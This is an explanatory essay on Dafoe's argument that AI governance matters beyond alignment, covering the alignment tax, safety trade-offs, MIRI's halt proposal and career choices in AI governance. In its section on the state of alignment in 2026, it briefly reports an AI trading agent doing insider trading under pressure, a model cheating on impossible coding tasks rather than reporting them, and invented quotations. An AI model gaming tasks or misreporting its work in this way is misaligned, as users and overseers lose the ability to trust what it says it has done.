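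In *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano (2019) divided the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Most of what Dafoe calls structural risk falls under coping with impacts. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Christiano named better institutions, ways to monitor and enforce agreements, and ways to build international trust as promising work outside technical safety. He also worried that AI systems negotiating badly could commit people to rash agreements, which the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis assumes won't happen. His division supports working on alignment as a separate problem, but it doesn't imply that the other problems can wait.

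### What safety costs

Christiano also popularised the idea of an alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned compared with building one that is not. Technical research can lower the tax, while persuasion and agreements can get developers to pay it. How much each kind of work matters depends on how high the tax is. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe described three possibilities:

- Safety is easy, and developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1–10% of the cost of developing the system.
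- Safety is of medium difficulty and costs 10–100% of development, measured in money, time or whatever else is scarce.
- Safety is hard or nearly impossible and costs more than 100% of development, perhaps much more. Dafoe compared this to a moon landing without a single test launch.

People who agree that safety is moderately difficult can disagree about what will happen. Some think companies already have enough reason to build safe systems, as they do with bridges. Others expect accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation that correct the incentives. Dafoe noted that this second view assumes recoverable accidents are sufficiently likely to happen before an unrecoverable one. He also included the views that humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, and that profit, rivalry and overconfidence will keep AI from being made safe even though safety is affordable.

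Dafoe argued that a steeper trade-off between safety and performance also makes governance harder. Suppose a project takes a year without safety work. If safety work adds 5% to that time, a careful developer finishes about 18 days after a careless rival, but if it adds 100%, the careful developer finishes a year after. The longer delay gives developers a much stronger incentive to break an agreement to be careful. So if alignment is very hard, that is a reason to do more governance work as well as more alignment research.

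If safety were easier to achieve, agreements would be easier to keep, which is a good argument for technical work. But Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether a breakthrough in safety always leads to safer AI in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a project Dafoe also worked on. It might not if developers respond by taking more risks. Suppose each step in capability adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, and competitors stop at ten steps, when the total risk is 10%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per step. If the competitors now feel safe enough to take 25 steps, the total risk rises to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and developers might respond less strongly, in which case the breakthrough would reduce the total risk. The example shows only that the benefit of alignment research depends on how competitors react to it.

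### How alignment stood in 2026

Some researchers now think alignment is near the easy end of Dafoe's scale. Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify his career, but that he knows of no convincing argument that it is the default outcome. Developers were training models by trial and error on tasks lasting at most about a week. He thought this was more likely to teach models to grab rewards quickly than to give them the ambitious, long-range goals that would motivate a takeover. He did see some risk when AI systems first become capable of a takeover.

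Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on alignment at the non-profits FAR.AI and Redwood Research, went further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He argued that more training had made models better at following their developers' intentions, whereas older theories predicted that it would give them goals of their own. He cited an experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure from its managers, bought shares on inside information. The agent misbehaved close to 0% of the time when its instructions strongly discouraged this, and close to 100% of the time when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the agent had been trying to please its managers.

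Critics answered that models often fail to do what users clearly want. One had asked a model for quotations from a PDF and received invented ones that looked like what he needed. Garriga-Alonso thought this was mainly a reliability problem but called it "a bit of an update". Another critic cited Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed to report infeasible tasks. These failures are far from a plot to seize power, but they are evidence against the claim that models do what their developers intend.

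The main dispute is how far any of this applies to much more capable systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said early in 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* combines a favourable view of current models with serious worry about later ones. It argues that the problem is about as hard as inventing the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, but much harder if the faults are difficult to see.

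The optimists' case does not weaken Dafoe's. Garriga-Alonso's list of problems to work on once alignment is solved includes preventing anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever" and stopping economic incentives from destroying everything of value. These outcomes resemble two of the four catastrophes Dafoe listed in 2018.

### Governance because alignment may come too late

Pessimism about alignment can also lead people to focus on governance. MIRI said in a January 2024 strategy update that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would now prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its governance researchers have since studied four possible paths for AI. MIRI favours an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous development. The other three are a national project leading to American dominance, lightly regulated private development,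 and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

MIRI and Dafoe could support the same treaty for different reasons. MIRI wants a halt mainly to prevent people from building a superintelligence they cannot align. A reliable method of alignment would remove most of that reason, but it would make Dafoe's argument more pressing, because states and companies could then trust their AI systems with far more power. This is a difference in emphasis, since MIRI's governance researchers also list great-power war and lasting authoritarian rule among the catastrophes they want to prevent.

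Other researchers think alignment is achievable but depends on politics. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies will not make it safe enough without regulation. Both positions are close to Dafoe's 2017 argument that governance gives researchers the time and incentive to solve the technical problem.

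A halt would also need a body strong enough to detect and stop a secret project in any country. Dafoe's warning about world authorities becoming tyrannical applies to such a body. MIRI argues for accepting that danger because it believes the alternative is extinction.

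## What the argument means for choosing a career

Dafoe's claim that solving alignment is not enough gives people a reason to care about governance, but it does not show that governance deserves more of their effort. Even if both problems need solving, an additional person may contribute far more to one than to the other.

A simple model, which is not Dafoe's own, can help compare work on alignment with work on governance. Let *a* be the chance that researchers solve alignment, and *g* the chance that things go well if they do. The chance of success is then *a* × *g*. The claim that solving alignment is not enough means only that *g* is less than 1. If *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.8, the chance of success is 40%. Raising *a* by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to that, while raising *g* by one adds 0.5, so effort does more good in alignment. If *a* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.5, a point on *g* adds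 0.9 and a point on *a* adds only 0.5. A higher chance of solving alignment therefore strengthens the case for working on governance.

In the model, success requires solving alignment, whereas Dafoe thinks a coordinated world could do well with alignment only partly solved. To include this possibility, let *h* be the chance that things go well without a solution to alignment, say 0.3. With *a* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.8, the chance of success rises to 55%. Raising *a* by one percentage point now adds only 0.5 points, because things might have gone well without a solution. Raising *g* by one point also adds 0.5, but governance work that raised both *g* and *h* by one point would add a full point. Someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone whatever governments agree would set *h* close to zero, which makes the result nearly the same as in the original model.

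Dafoe's 2020 essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 50 from other foreseen human-made risks. Read loosely, these figures put *a* near 0.9 and *g* near 0.98, so raising either by one percentage point is worth almost the same. But removing one point from a 10% risk means cutting it by a tenth, while removing one point from a 2% risk means halving it, which is probably much harder. Alignment therefore looks like the better target on Ord's figures.

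Estimates like these assign each catastrophe to its most direct cause. Dafoe argued in the essay that a risk factor, Ord's term for something that indirectly makes catastrophe more likely, can matter as much as a direct cause. Humanity might be able to recover from a war between great powers, but the war could leave governments too hostile to agree on anything about AI. Dafoe compared this with cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

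### What an extra researcher would add

A percentage point can be harder to gain in one field than in the other. When *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.8, a point gained in alignment is worth more than a point gained in governance, by 0.8 to 0.5, but someone who could raise *g* by twice as much as *a* would still do more good in governance. How much someone can raise each may depend more on the person than on the problem, since a gifted experimenter who hates meetings would probably contribute little to a treaty negotiation.

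The two chances may also move together, because safety and governance can be complements as well as substitutes. If each point gained on *g* also added half a point to *a*, governance would add 0.9 in the same example, slightly more than alignment would.

The value of working on alignment also depends on what other people would have done anyway. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe set out a case against funding alignment on these grounds, although he does not accept its conclusion. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to work on alignment, because AI assistants make good products only if they do what customers ask. People motivated by safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and they may have brought it forward by a few years. Dafoe suggested that if nobody had invested in safety research,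 the field might have lost two years before the market demanded a solution and other researchers supplied it.

He still thought the research a good bet, but he concluded that people should look for work that the market would not pay for in time. He compared this work to the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. The equivalent for AGI would be protection against faults that earlier systems do not have, perhaps including deception. A two-year delay is short for a consumer product, but it could be decisive if the first dangerous systems arrived during it.

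Competition can also undo what governance reformers achieve. Dafoe's example, from his earlier research on technology, is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. This became untenable after 1853, when Americans arrived in steamships armed with cannon and demanded trade. A country that gives up a dangerous kind of AI may likewise be able to do so only until a rival pulls far enough ahead. This is a reason to favor work on agreements between rivals over work on one country's rules, though each country needs its own rules to keep an agreement.

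### Dafoe's own advice

In the preface to his 2018 agenda, Dafoe wrote that he had deliberately avoided giving strong advice about which work to prioritise. He was willing to advise individuals, but he thought the research community should cover a vast range of questions, with people specialising according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. He declined to rank questions within AI governance, so the preface does not settle how governance compares with technical research.

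The agenda advises researchers to favour questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit them personally. A question is more likely to be tractable if the researcher has a well-defined strategy for it, or can tackle it without solving everything else first. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer would not directly add to anyone's profit or power. By that standard, neither making today's chatbots more obedient nor helping one government get ahead of another is especially neglected. Dafoe's simplest rule was to start with whichever questions "most grab you".

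Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that nobody yet knew which core problems were precise and self-contained enough for people to concentrate on. He therefore advised newcomers against looking for the single most neglected problem with the most leverage. He suggested they get a general sense of the field, then ask what they were good at, what motivated them, and which community of scholars or policymakers they would be comfortable in.

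In the 2020 essay, Dafoe used this to argue for a "broad and diverse portfolio" of research, policy work and field-building. Uncertainty about which dangers will matter most is a good reason for a field to work on several of them. It is less helpful to one person, who can't work on everything and needs to know which areas are short of people. Most lawyers and most machine-learning engineers can choose by comparative advantage, but that doesn't settle the choice for someone who could do either kind of work well.

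### Preparing people instead of plans

Dafoe also prefers breadth because of how he thinks research influences events. He assumes that chief executives, generals, diplomats, heads of state and others will at some point make very important decisions, and that research is useful because it produces assets that help them decide well. Some of these assets are technical solutions or insights that a researcher can write down, and others are competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

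Dafoe described a product model, in which research is valuable mainly for answering a specific question, as when a government funds work on a COVID-19 vaccine. He preferred the field-building model, in which research is valuable mainly because it trains people, brings in new kinds of expertise, and gives thoughtful researchers authority. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the written product. He thought the product mattered more in AI safety research, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

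Dafoe's argument need not change most researchers' daily work. He thought most people should probably still concentrate on producing good research, and he compared this to how governments fund basic science. Governments award grants on scientific merit but justify the spending by its by-products, such as trained people and new companies.

He gave no calculation behind the 80%. He pointed out that researchers have a career interest in playing up the value of their findings, but as the director of an institute that trains people, he had a similar interest in playing up training. The model is also hard to test, because people learn something from almost any project.

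Dafoe expected written answers to matter more as particular problems became urgent, and some problems now are. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) said that much of its work on risk management would probably concern how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union. A company facing a legal deadline needs an answer to a specific question, so written answers probably account for a larger share of the value of research today than they did in 2020.

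Dafoe's main example of why plans are not enough is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race and the need for global control. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have planned for, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, and the characters of a few powerful men.

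The most serious proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946. Dafoe thought it would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, almost defeated it, and the American negotiator Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it badly. Groves also helped persuade American leaders that they would keep their nuclear monopoly for a long time. They could not easily correct him because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies.

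Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail. Trying to write one can still teach people what they will need to know. When the time comes to negotiate, there should be experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to the negotiation and whom the people in power already trust.

The history is good evidence that a plan is not enough, but weaker evidence that better-prepared people would have succeeded. In 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure. If he was right, more capable American advisers might have improved the offer without getting Stalin to accept it. AI also looks harder to control in one respect. The 1946 report identified the steps in nuclear production that were dangerous in themselves, whereas a powerful AI system built for a harmless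 task can often do a harmful one.

### From career advice to careers

Dafoe probably doesn't deserve sole credit for the growth of careers in AI governance, because other people were making the same case at the same time. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for 80,000 Hours, Brundage called policy "just as important" as technical research and relatively more neglected. He warned that mistakes in policy could lead to disaster even if researchers learned to control a machine intelligence. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, mentioned the guide's recent launch on 6 June, about a month before the first draft of Dafoe's agenda. The guide has since changed and now links to Dafoe's interview and talk, so some of its wording may have been added later. Brundage worked at the same Oxford institute that housed GovAI, which makes shared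 ideas a more likely explanation than coincidence or one man's influence.

Other advice from 2017 is more clearly connected to Dafoe's argument. One recruiter in the field warned that most newcomers, however talented, could not yet contribute directly, because nobody knew which policies to push for. The recruiter advised them to build their skills and look for influential posts, so that they could act once that became clearer. Dafoe commented on a draft of this advice, which closely resembles his field-building model. The recruiter no longer endorses the advice.

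In August 2024, 80,000 Hours replaced technical safety research with governance and policy at the top of its list of careers (*Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, 2024). Some of its reasons match Dafoe's. Risks other than misalignment might make up most of the possible bad outcomes, though 80,000 Hours called this highly uncertain. Better decisions about the pace of development might give safety researchers more time, and policy would probably be needed to get developers to use their discoveries.

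Other reasons had more to do with the job market and politics at the time. There were many more governance jobs than before, governments seemed readier to act, and AI companies were resisting regulation. 80,000 Hours also thought governance was still the less developed field. It did not cite Dafoe, and the two were not entirely independent, because Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and also funded GovAI. Despite the change of order, 80,000 Hours still expected technical research to be the best option for many people who suit it.

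80,000 Hours has since made AI its main focus, a choice it described as a bet that might not pay off. Its website now lists extreme power concentration and great power conflict among its core problems, along with power-seeking AI. These resemble three of Dafoe's four catastrophes, but many people had written about these dangers by then.

GovAI grew from five full-time researchers in 2018 to nine in 2020. By the end of 2025, it had a research team of 17 and 40 full-time staff in all, including visitors. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024.

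Interest in GovAI has grown much faster than the organisation. GovAI reported that applications to its main fellowship rose more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024. They then nearly doubled to 18,000 in 2025, when it hosted about 80 fellows, so there were more than 200 applications for each place. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that expertise is still uncomfortably scarce inside governments and other key institutions. Expertise can be scarce even when applicants are plentiful, because a shortage of experienced people does not create entry-level posts. But the number of applicants complicates the idea that governance is neglected. A newcomer who wins a fellowship may take the place of someone almost as good, and will add more in a role that few others could fill. GovAI has found roles like this outside research, and in 2026 it opened a fellowship track for people with experience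 in areas such as operations, communications and management.

About 60% of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Some of its early staff have moved into more senior roles. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, later led governance work at OpenAI. She is now the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Carrick Flynn, the founding assistant director, moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. Helen Toner, a former GovAI affiliate who is now on its board, is that centre's interim executive director.

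Dafoe applied this reasoning to his own career. He was informally advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and he told 80,000 Hours that he joined the company because he could advise them better from inside. He believes that much in a crisis depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring.

These careers fit the field-building model, but GovAI may not have caused them. It chooses capable people who already want to work on governance, and many would have found similar jobs without it. It is harder still to show that their work has made anyone safer. Markus Anderljung of GovAI had unusually direct influence on policy as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the riskiest general-purpose AI systems. But to show that he reduced risk, we would need to know what the code would have contained without him and whether companies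 behave more safely because of it.

People in influential jobs also have more opportunity to do harm. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, political jobs of this kind carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers, and people in them may never learn whether a policy they helped to pass did any good. The experts 80,000 Hours surveyed disagree about jobs at leading AI companies, even when they have similar views of the risks, because most such jobs may speed up AI before adequate safety measures are in place.

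Technical safety researchers also have to worry that their work may speed up AI development. When Dafoe described how the market rewards alignment, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin, raised the objection that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made AI more useful and so hastened the technology its inventors feared. Wiblin himself answered that developers would have needed a similar technique eventually, so withholding it would at best have caused a delay.
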